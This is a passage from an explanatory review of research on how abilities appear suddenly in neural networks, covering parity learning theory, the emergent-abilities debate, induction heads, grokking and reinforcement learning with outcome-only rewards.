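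Kim and Suzuki proved a stronger result for a one-layer transformer that writes out the intermediate products before its final answer. If the network receives the correct earlier products at each stage of training, a single gradient update is enough to learn parity, because each stage then depends on only two numbers and the gradient identifies both clearly. They had adapted the network to the task by giving it a layer that turns the average of two inputs into their product, and attention that depends only on position. The result shows how much information the intermediate values add to the gradient, but an ordinary language model would not learn parity in one update.

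In a second version, the network had to continue from its own intermediate products, including wrong ones. Kim and Suzuki proved that it could still learn the task in a number of updates that grows only logarithmically, if extra data helped it filter out uninformative steps.

Wies and colleagues extended their result from parity to any function that a computer can calculate in a reasonable time. Such a function breaks down into simple logical operations, and a network can learn it efficiently if training supplies the result of every operation. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, some of these functions cannot be learned efficiently from inputs and final answers alone, whatever the training method. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few intermediate results could bring a similar benefit. For a parity over half the inputs, one result halfway through would not be enough, because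 the network would still have to learn a parity over a quarter of the inputs.

### Ways around the parity limit

Some methods can learn parity efficiently. Each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, so a computer can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school algebra. As Kim and Suzuki note, this takes a number of examples proportional to d and a number of operations proportional to d³. For 100 inputs, that is roughly a hundred examples and a million operations, even if 50 of the inputs matter. Elimination works because it combines individual examples, whereas a gradient averages over them.

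The proofs of hardness therefore apply to learners that receive nothing but slightly inaccurate averages. Wies and colleagues acknowledge that their negative result does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which updates the network from a few examples at a time. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities efficiently if the network starts from specially constructed weights. In effect, such a network runs another learning algorithm inside itself. Developers start from random weights, so this result matters more for theory than for practice, but it disproves the general claim that neural networks cannot learn parity.

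Later work has brought the theory closer to actual training. Earlier proofs assumed an average over all possible inputs, and Kim and Suzuki extended the hardness result to a finite set of examples. The leap rule also assumes a new example at every step, while real training often reuses data. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that reuse lowers the number of examples needed for a leap of k ≥ 2 from about d^(k−1) to about d^(k/2). For the four-input product with d = 100, that would mean 10,000 examples instead of a million. Reuse would not necessarily save computing time, and the number of examples would still rise steeply with the size of the leap.

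### Mutation and gradient descent compared

In a population of 3,600, chance outweighs any difference in fitness much smaller than 1 in 3,600. Gradient descent has no such limit apart from noise and rounding, so even a very small gradient adds up over many steps if it keeps the same direction. This is why gradient descent can learn the four-input parity, even though using any three of the inputs alone doesn't improve the score.

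A network's weight can be partly in place, whereas an Avida instruction is either present or absent. A weight of 0.2 on a relevant input is a slightly better precursor than a weight of 0.1, and the loss reflects the difference, however weakly. If an Avida instruction has no effect until another instruction joins it, there is no slope to follow. This matters more than the randomness of mutation. Whitelam and colleagues proved that very small random changes to a network's weights, filtered by their effect on the loss, follow the same average path as gradient descent.

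The two processes also differ in whether they make progress during a long wait. Under Durrett and Moseley's theorem, the waiting time for two neutral mutations follows an exponential distribution, as radioactive decay does. A population that has waited 1,000 generations is, on average, no closer to getting both mutations than one that has just started, because it still consists almost entirely of the original type. A network on a parity plateau usually does get closer to a solution as it trains, so it can be making steady progress even while its score is flat.

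Evolving populations have an advantage over gradient descent when an improvement requires passing through a worse intermediate step. Some carriers of a harmful mutation survive long enough for a second mutation to compensate for it, while gradient descent with small steps and exact gradients never raises the loss. Training on a few examples at a time adds noise that can raise the loss, but none of these theorems establishes how often this helps a network reach a new ability.

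Neither learning nor evolution needs a reward for every precursor, and both can acquire a small number of unrewarded parts in a reasonable time. Beyond that, the wait usually grows very quickly. In the examples above, one more harmful mutation multiplies it by 5,000, and one more input in a bare product multiplies it by 100. Neutral mutations are the exception, since a third multiplies the wait by only about ten, as long as the population is large and nothing breaks the earlier parts. In both processes, a reward partway through a long gap shortens the wait enormously, even if the reward is for something other than the target ability.

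## Training experiments: sudden learning in networks that predict text or numbers

The staircase and leap results are about small networks learning functions that mathematicians chose, whereas language models learn from text. Researchers first noticed sudden abilities in language models by comparing fully trained models of different sizes, and then debated whether the abilities really appeared suddenly.

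### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and collected dozens of examples. One was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion weights scored close to zero, but at that size the score rose well above chance. Google's LaMDA showed the same jump at 68 billion. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted either jump.

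Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced most sudden jumps in ability to the scoring. Of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option highest.

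The effect of exact matching is easy to calculate. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens, the chance of a fully correct answer is about p^L. (This treats errors as independent, which is only roughly true.) For a ten-token answer:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
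| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

At 60% per token, a model would more often than not get no answers right on a 100-question test. Pretraining rewards the probability of each correct token, so it rewards every step down this table, even though an ability like this looks sudden.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. They also produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing harsh scoring methods.

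Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. They considered this at best a partial explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied by rescoring LaMDA's multiple-choice answers by the probability it gave each option, and those jumps disappeared too. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought this did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

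Neither study could have settled the matter. Both compared a handful of model sizes (four for GPT-3), and neither followed a single network through training. Both also averaged over many questions, which can smooth out jumps that occur at different sizes for different questions.

### Fifty training runs

Saved checkpoints let researchers follow an individual network as it learns. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The models ranged from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each size had ten training runs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights.

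In one task, the model read a string of tokens, then the same string again without its last token, and had to predict the missing token. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned this, but some of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at very different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low until it jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Since the answer is a single token, the multiplication in the table cannot explain the jump. Baherwani and colleagues saw similar jumps when models had to continue a numbered list or work out which of two people in a sentence had received something.

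These jumps may have been less sudden than they look on the charts. Most of the checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, or 0.7% of the run, so a change spread over several hundred steps would look instantaneous. Charts of probability also hide very early progress. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand cuts the loss by about ten bits, which pretraining strongly rewards, but it is too small to see on such a chart. Each result also comes from a single prompt. Different prompts for the same task jumped at different times, so an average over prompts would rise more gradually.

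Logarithmic measures avoid the problem with small probabilities, and they also show transitions. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compared the log-probabilities that models gave to correct sentences and to versions with a grammatical error. For most kinds of error, the gap widened during the same stretch of training in which accuracy rose. Different points of grammar improved at different times, while the overall training loss fell smoothly. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that on some tests, models switched back and forth between ways of generalising, which smooth improvement cannot produce. This happened even when the score was the difference in probability between right and wrong answers.

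### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a text. For every token, a head gives a weight to each earlier token and brings in information mainly from those with the highest weights. These weights are the head's attention pattern.

Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that could do a task with the one just before it. For each head, they ran the earlier checkpoint with that head's attention pattern replaced by the later checkpoint's pattern on the same prompt, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and replacing fewer recovered less.

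The earlier checkpoint must therefore already have contained nearly everything else the task required, and could process the information once its heads attended to the right places. This is useful hidden progress, but the test needs a later checkpoint that has the ability, so it cannot detect an ability in advance. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. However, for the copying task in the largest model, the heads chosen for different prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as random choices would, so the result is not specific to one prompt.

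To see why attention patterns take so long to learn, the researchers trained small transformers on artificial tasks whose correct patterns they knew. In one task, each of 16 outputs was the parity of three of the 16 inputs. The loss fell in jumps, and at one jump they examined closely, two heads had just located the inputs for one of the outputs. When the researchers biased the heads towards the right inputs, the network learned the task almost at once, with no plateau. With eight relevant inputs per output instead of three, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this help, but learned the task in under 1,000 with it.

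Networks with more heads did better on these tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so a network with more heads is more likely to find it. That would also help explain why larger language models acquire abilities earlier.

Training first on a different kind of data can also help a model learn a skill sooner. Baherwani and colleagues trained some models on artificial data, either nested brackets or the output of simple grid-based programs, and then on ordinary text. These models learned to complete repeated phrases earlier than models trained only on text, but they did not consistently learn to continue numbered lists earlier. The evidence is weak because the experiment used only four random seeds, but it suggests that a model can learn precursors of a text skill from data that contains no text.

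### Two heads that depend on each other

Completing a repeated phrase is the best-understood case of an ability that needs two parts. Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later contains "Ada" again. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Lovelace" is marked as having followed "Ada". At the second "Ada", a copy head in a later layer, which researchers usually call an induction head, searches for a token that followed "Ada", finds "Lovelace" and raises its probability. Neither head can complete the phrase alone, because the previous-token head only makes the record and the copy head needs that record to find "Lovelace".

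In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the pair in small transformers and wrote that "presumably" neither head reduces the loss on its own. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with randomly chosen labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to give its label. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to 99.99%.

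The researchers then used a method they call clamping, which holds part of the mechanism in its finished form from the start of training while the network learns the rest. With the previous-token step clamped, the loss still fell abruptly, but took about 75,000 steps to do so instead of 200,000. The loss fell smoothly from the start when the network had to learn only how to copy the label, and fairly smoothly when it had to learn only how to match the two characters. So each part can develop gradually, and the jump comes from having to learn several of them together.

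As with the four weights in the parity example, training rewards each part from the beginning, but only weakly until the others have grown.

The plateau at 50% also shows that part of the skill was useful early. There were five possible labels, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time, but a network that picks either of the two labels in the sequence is right half the time. Copying a label therefore improves accuracy before the network can tell which one to copy. But heads in the first layer contributed to this early performance, so the early benefit may not have trained the head that later did the copying.

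In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on artificial languages to test more directly whether the previous-token head is rewarded on its own. In the simplest language, the next token depended only on the current token, except in repeated passages. When Howe removed the repetition, knowing the previous token did not help, and the previous-token head did not form in any of ten runs, although Howe had predicted that it would. In another language, knowing the previous token helped with prediction even without repetition, and the head formed in all ten runs in which Howe had prevented the network from learning to copy.

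Ordinary text is probably more like the second language. To predict what follows "York", for example, it helps to know whether the previous word was "New". Public checkpoints fit this. By around one billion tokens, the previous-token head in Pythia had reached about ten times its initial strength, but the models could hardly copy at all. By the next checkpoint, at about two billion, they copied very well. Howe found the same order in two generations of OLMo, a separate family of models. In text, the previous-token head therefore seems to be a precursor that training rewards for another use.

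The runs with repetition in the simplest language are more surprising. Knowing the previous token helped only with copying there, yet the previous-token head passed Howe's threshold about 975 steps before copying ability did, or roughly 15% of the way through training. Even a weak copy head gives the previous-token head a small reward, which could explain why the previous-token head developed first.

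The parts that produce an ability can also be replaced later in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) identified the copy heads in three models, each with about a billion weights in use, at successive checkpoints. Of all the heads that copied either when the ability first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third copied at both points. Examining a finished model is therefore an unreliable way to learn how it acquired an ability.

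### Two kinds of outcome from the same training

Random seeds can also explain sudden jumps in performance between model sizes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of seeds to train small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did badly.

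As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. Suppose the chance of success is 30%, 50% and 70% at three increasing sizes. Someone who trains one network at each size may well see two failures and then a success, and conclude that the largest size has crossed a threshold. With different random seeds, the smallest network might succeed and the next one fail.

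There was also a real threshold, but at a much smaller size. Single-layer networks never generalised to longer numbers, however wide they were, even though they were perfect on the lengths they were trained on. Successful runs first appeared with three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

When Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, the results still formed two groups, so strict scoring did not create the two peaks. This result is harder to dismiss than a jump in probability, because the loss reflects improvements even when the correct answer is very unlikely.

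The same pattern appeared in larger models tested on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Training large models from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero and the rest scored 25% or more. With over 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. The larger model reliably reached that level with 10%.

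This skill was modest. Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so the two groups differed mostly in whether a model had learned to answer in the required format. The models had also learned much of what they needed in their original pretraining. Still, the two peaks remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer, and a split this clear would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

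### Jumps hidden in a smooth loss curve

The overall loss usually falls smoothly even when individual skills appear suddenly, because it averages over a great many skills. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills, each of which takes 100 steps and lowers the average loss by 0.002 bits. If the skills are spread evenly over 100,000 steps, the model is learning about one at any time, and the average loss falls by two bits over the whole run at a nearly constant rate. But on the examples that need a particular skill, the loss may fall by several bits within the 100 steps it takes to learn that skill.

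Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps without deciding beforehand which skills to test. They tracked the loss on each example separately. Because one example may need several skills, they also divided each change in loss according to the direction in which the weights had moved.

A direction here is a fixed combination of changes to many weights. If the weights move a short distance along several directions at once, the change in an example's loss is approximately

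Σ (slope of the example's loss along the direction) × (distance moved along it)

with one term for each direction. One step of training might lower the loss on a sum by 0.3 bits through movement along one direction and raise it by 0.1 through movement along another. The ordinary loss curve records only the net fall of 0.2. Kangaslahti and colleagues added a correction for curvature and chose the directions in which the loss curved most sharply. For each direction, they then grouped together examples whose loss had changed at similar times.

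They tried this on a network with nine million weights that added three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the hundreds from the tens and units, but it did not isolate carrying, the skill of adding a 1 from the column to the right. At most 51% of the examples in any group involved a carry. When they split the loss by direction, that figure rose to 97%. More than a third of the new groups also had a jump after the overall loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

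The comparison slightly favours the new method because it forms separate groups for each direction, which gives it more chances to produce a pure group. An older method that splits the loss by individual weights has the same advantage, but its best group reached only 79%.

The researchers also applied the method to a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of examples with a simple grammatical description, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. They chose these descriptions partly by hand. Along one direction, the loss on nouns that rename a preceding noun rose when the loss on similar-looking nouns in lists fell, and vice versa. Training can favour a change that worsens prediction on some text if the average loss falls. The method needs very frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation,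 so nobody yet knows how many sudden jumps in learning occur in a large model.

A jump can also go unnoticed when easier methods are enough for most questions. For *In-Context Algebra* (2025), Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of equations in which letters stood for elements of a mathematical group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements. The letters' meanings changed with every sequence, so the network had to work them out from the earlier equations. Once a sequence contained 200 equations, the network could answer about 90% of questions by copying. Accuracy on the others stayed low early in training and then rose abruptly. By the end, the network could recognise an element that leaves others unchanged and rule out impossible answers. Its accuracy was also almost perfect on groups that were not in its training data.

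### Progress inside the network before the score changes

The best-known evidence of hidden progress comes from the addition networks that first showed grokking. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how such a network does clock arithmetic once it has learned a general method. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Each hour is 30°, so the sum is 270° + 150° = 420°, the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network represents numbers by the sines and cosines of such angles and combines them with standard trigonometric identities, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

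Once they knew the method, the researchers could measure how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, calls such a measurement a progress measure. One example is the restricted loss, which is the network's loss when it can use only the sines and cosines that the final method needs. These measures showed that the general method formed gradually while accuracy on unseen sums stayed near chance. Accuracy rose as the method was completed, and the network then lost the parts that had memorised individual sums.

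Nanda's team had to understand the finished network before they could define their measures. Researchers have since looked for measures that don't require this. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reviews earlier measures for parity (2022), for Nanda's task, and for other mathematical groups, each of which depends on the structure of its task. It proposes measures that can be used without knowing that structure and reports that they also reveal hidden progress on these tasks, though they reveal less about what the network is doing. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) studies clock arithmetic and tracks how much of the network's internal activity depends only on the sum of the two numbers. Its results add to the evidence that the network's internal features change while the training loss is almost flat.

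Progress measures do not always give much warning. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to decide whether two numbers were both odd or both even. In one run, the network fitted its training examples by epoch 375 (an epoch is one pass through the data) but did not reach 95% accuracy on unseen examples until about epoch 9,600. Their version of the restricted loss for this task began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary loss on unseen examples did.

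Lin and Wang detected the change much earlier with an experiment that resembles the replays in Avida. They restarted training from points all along the plateau and briefly altered the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the run just described, the alterations had no consistent effect before about epoch 5,000. From then on, although accuracy was still at chance, the higher they set the weight decay, the sooner the network generalised. They found a similar change in two other tasks. The method takes a lot of computation, with 3,310 restarts for that one run. It shows that the network's state has changed but doesn't identify any part of the later ability.

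### What training had rewarded

Training rewarded the precursors in most of these experiments. Copying, grammar and carrying all help to predict the training data, so their sudden appearance is evidence that abilities can emerge abruptly, but not that they can emerge from unrewarded steps. A precursor that depends on others may bring only a tiny reward at first, but gradient descent can build on that, as it does when networks learn parity.

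Some of the abilities, however, never earned any reward. Zhao and colleagues never trained their networks on 40-digit sums, the grokking networks earned no reward for the sums held back as a test, and Todd and colleagues never trained their network on the new groups. These abilities are by-products, like the simulated glucose-eaters' ability to live on other foods. The precursors of the networks' abilities were rewarded, because methods that work on new examples also work on the training examples.

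Training still rewards changes during grokking, though grokking can look like an exception because the network gets every training sum right before it comes to rely on the general method. The loss still falls a little as the network becomes more confident in its correct answers, and weight decay favours solutions with smaller weights. Lin and Wang's results suggest that weight decay determines the speed of the change late in the plateau. The general method can therefore grow stronger while accuracy on the training examples stays the same.

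Howe's language without repetition is the clearest test of a precursor with no reward at all, and the previous-token head failed to form in it. This fits the rule that a weight doesn't change when the slope is zero, but the result comes from only ten small networks. Random starting weights do supply some useful structure by chance. When Singh and colleagues allowed only one of the eight second-layer heads to work at a time, each could learn the labelling task, but some took much longer than others from the same starting point. A useful starting weight is a precursor that training never rewarded, though training must then build on it.

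These experiments don't establish how a large model acquires a complicated ability. The Pythia models had fewer than half a billion weights, and their tasks were simple. Researchers know the parts of copying and can build a language in which one of those parts is useless. Nobody has a comparable list for finding and exploiting a software flaw, so nobody can yet check which parts of that ability pretraining rewards.

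## Reinforcement learning experiments that reward only the final answer

Pretraining rewards a precursor that helps even slightly, but reinforcement learning with an outcome reward rewards only a correct final result. Researchers have tested whether language models can still learn to do something new from outcome rewards, mostly using mathematics, programming and puzzles, because a computer can check the answers.

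### When every attempt fails

Most of these experiments use GRPO, a training method in which the model writes a group of attempts at each problem. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and the method converts the reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If 1 of 16 attempts succeeds, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the success gets an advantage of 3.9 and each failure gets −0.26.

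If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the reward then gives training no direction, and that this happens most often with the problems the model most needs to learn from. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) call this the zero-reward barrier in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*

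Suppose each attempt has a 0.0001 chance of success. A group of 16 then contains a success with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 0.16%, so the model learns from only about one group in 625. Training usually covers many problems at once. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used 48 problems per training step with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. With a 0.0001 chance per attempt, a success would turn up about once every 13 steps. If the chance were one in a billion, the first success would take 1.3 million steps on average. A thousand steps took about three days on 16 high-end processors, so 1.3 million would take more than ten years.

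Each success can make later ones more frequent. Suppose each success raises the odds of success on all the problems by 5%. It then takes about 47 successes to raise a low success rate tenfold. With 768 attempts per step, the rate takes about 250 steps to rise from 0.01% to 0.1%, about 25 more to reach 1%, and about three more to reach 10%. A chart of the success rate would look flat for most of the run and then jump, even though every success raised the odds by the same 5%.

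### A puzzle language the model had never seen

Sun and colleagues looked for a task that their model, the four-billion-weight Qwen3-4B-Instruct, could not have learned in pretraining. They started from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it. In the main set, the model had to write a program that accepted a robot only if its tape contained a given sequence of colours.

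Before training, the model scored 0% at pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds. This doesn't prove that success was impossible. If the model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles and failed every time, its average success rate could still have been about 1 in 4,000.

Training made no progress with a pass/fail reward, which required a program to pass every test case. Sun and colleagues then tried a dense reward equal to the share of test cases passed. This score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, but still almost no program passed every test. One likely reason is that a program can earn partial credit without solving the puzzle. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is correct.

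The researchers succeeded when they warmed up the model with partial credit and then switched to a pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, and then the share jumped to nearly 100%.

The jump came when training rewarded only the final outcome, but the earlier warm-up had rewarded partly correct programs. Without that warm-up, the same pass/fail reward had no effect. Pretraining had also taught the model to read instructions and write code. So this is good evidence that an ability can appear abruptly, but not that it can appear without its precursors being rewarded.

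Sun and colleagues describe the plateau as exploration that ended when the model discovered the key strategy. Steady growth from a very low success rate would look much the same on their chart. At a rate of 0.1%, for instance, 450 steps would include about 350 successes. Under either explanation, a shortage of successes seems to have delayed the jump, because it came earlier when the researchers saved successful programs and reused them in training.

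The same plateau and jump appeared with a larger model from another family, and on two other kinds of programming task. The method did not work on a harder set of puzzles, where partial credit rose modestly and levelled off, and no program ever passed every test.

### Which easier tasks help

Easier puzzles can replace partial credit, but only if they are the right kind. Sun and colleagues trained a model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate sets of about equal difficulty, and finally on the target puzzles, which depend on finding patterns rather than on arithmetic. When the intermediate set required recognising repeating patterns of colours, the model went on to almost master the target puzzles. It made little progress on them when the intermediate set required reading the colours as binary digits and comparing the resulting number with a threshold.

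Prakash and Buvanesh found something similar with a task that needs almost no outside knowledge. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, in which several branches run outwards from a central node, and asked it to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. In the hard version, with ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never succeeded. Picking a branch at random and following it correctly would give the right answer about one time in ten, so the model probably couldn't even follow a branch reliably.

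All four training methods tested on the hard version of the task stayed at zero success. One used a plain outcome reward. Another encouraged varied attempts, in the hope that one would succeed. The other two, VinePPO and Progress Rewards, are meant to reward intermediate steps. They estimate how good a step is by having a model finish the attempt several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. The step's reward is the difference between the two success rates. If every continuation fails, both rates are zero, so the step's reward is zero too.

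Progress Rewards can use a different model to write the continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh tried this with two models that could already solve 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. Roughly half or more of the steps earned a non-zero reward, but the model being trained still learned nothing useful and often filled its answers with repeated characters. They suspect the helper models were too different from the trained model, so steps that were useful to the helpers were not useful to it. Rewarding intermediate steps can therefore fail even when the reward isn't zero. All four methods worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

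Then they went back to the plain outcome reward and added easier graphs to the training data, in equal proportion.

| Easier graphs in the mixture | Did the model learn the hard graphs? | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of five nodes | Yes | Solve both kinds of graph |
| Two branches of five nodes | No | Often explore two branches, then answer |
| Five branches of two nodes | No | Look up the answer in the list, without backtracking |
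| All three kinds | Yes | Solve all four kinds of graph |

In both failed mixtures, the model solved the easier graphs with shortcuts that earned full reward but did not help on the harder graphs. Rewarding an easier version of a task therefore does not always teach the model a skill it needs for the harder one.

In Avida, by contrast, no particular simpler function was necessary for EQU. But after the researchers removed one or two rewarded functions, at least six remained, while each failed graph mixture included only one easier task. When Prakash and Buvanesh included all three easier tasks, they didn't need to know in advance which one would help.

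### An implicit curriculum

Developers usually train models on problems of many difficulties at once. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a mixture can lead a model from solving easy problems to solving hard ones, even though nobody orders the problems or rewards intermediate steps.

They analysed a small transformer that has to apply a list of L instructions, one after another, and receives a reward only if the final result is right. It can already carry out any single instruction. What it has to learn is which instruction to use at each point. If Δ is roughly the chance of getting a step right, the success rate on a problem of L steps is about Δ^L, apart from lucky guesses. Huang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the strength of the gradient is proportional to

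Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

The first factor is tiny when the problem is too long for the model to succeed. The second shrinks as the model runs out of mistakes to correct. The formula gives these relative strengths:

| Chance of getting each step right | 5-step problems | 15-step problems | 45-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.016 | 0.000015 | 0.00000000000001 |
| 90% | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 99% | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

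At first, the model learns only from the 5-step problems. As that training makes each step more reliable, the model also begins to learn from the 15-step problems, and later from the 45-step ones. For simplicity, the table uses the same reliability for every problem length. In the theory, longer problems start with lower reliability because the model must divide its attention among more instructions.

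If the mixture contains no problems of intermediate length, the model nearly masters the short ones before the long ones provide a useful gradient. By then the gradient from the short problems is also weak, because few mistakes remain, so the score on the long problems stays flat for a long time and then rises quickly. Huang and colleagues proved that spacing the problem lengths more closely makes these plateaus much shorter. In a test with a small network, training on 5-step and 35-step problems left the score on the longer ones near zero throughout training, while with a mixture of 5, 15 and 45 steps, progress on each length helped the network learn the next.

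Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary language models to multiply, rewarding only exactly correct products. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to multiply three-digit or four-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy within 100 training steps. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 steps. The researchers then compared training mixtures with small gaps between lengths, such as every length from three to nine digits, to mixtures with large gaps, such as only three, six and nine digits. With small gaps, the models learned the lengths in order of difficulty. With large gaps, accuracy on the middle length improved only after a long plateau, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero.

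Rewarding the final answer to an easy problem can also reward a precursor of a harder one. The first five steps of a 45-step problem are themselves a 5-step problem, so a model that solves the short one has practised part of the long one. This is similar to the leap rule for ordinary training, which says that the time needed depends mainly on the longest stretch without a simpler signal.

The theory covers only problems that differ in length and assumes that the model already has the skill for each step. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard real-world problems may need rare skills that never come up in easier ones. The theory doesn't explain where those skills would come from.

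### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current methods do the latter. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

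Their argument depends on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will solve it at least once in 256 attempts about 92% of the time. If training raises the 1% to 50%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem. Yue and colleagues therefore tested models with many attempts per problem, both before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version did with 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on single attempts from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

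Lucky guesses could explain part of this. The answers in AIME, a mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked an original model's reasoning by hand on 25 very hard questions it had answered correctly, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is almost impossible.

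Later work supports their view that much of the gain came from abilities the original model already had. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had an original model write solutions to AIME problems, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The success rate on single attempts rose from 10% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised its rate to 13.2%. Within 256 attempts, the combined model solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, which suggests that training had made some of the rarer solutions less likely.

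The original model therefore already had most of what it needed except for a small number of choices, much as the earlier checkpoints in the Pythia experiments lacked only the right attention patterns. The usual word for this, "sharpening", is slightly misleading, because reinforcement learning relied on the reward to identify which choices to favour. When Zhang and colleagues tried a sampling method that simply favoured outputs already likely under the original model, they found no consistent gain on AIME.

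The puzzle experiment is the strongest counterexample to Yue and colleagues' conclusion, because the model went from 0% at pass@128 to nearly 100%. But the two results are compatible. Yue and colleagues tested published models on problems that the original models could often solve with enough attempts, so training mostly improved existing abilities. Sun and colleagues chose puzzles that the model could not solve, and their training had to include a dense reward. They conclude that reinforcement learning can either improve existing abilities or produce new ones, depending on the task and the training.

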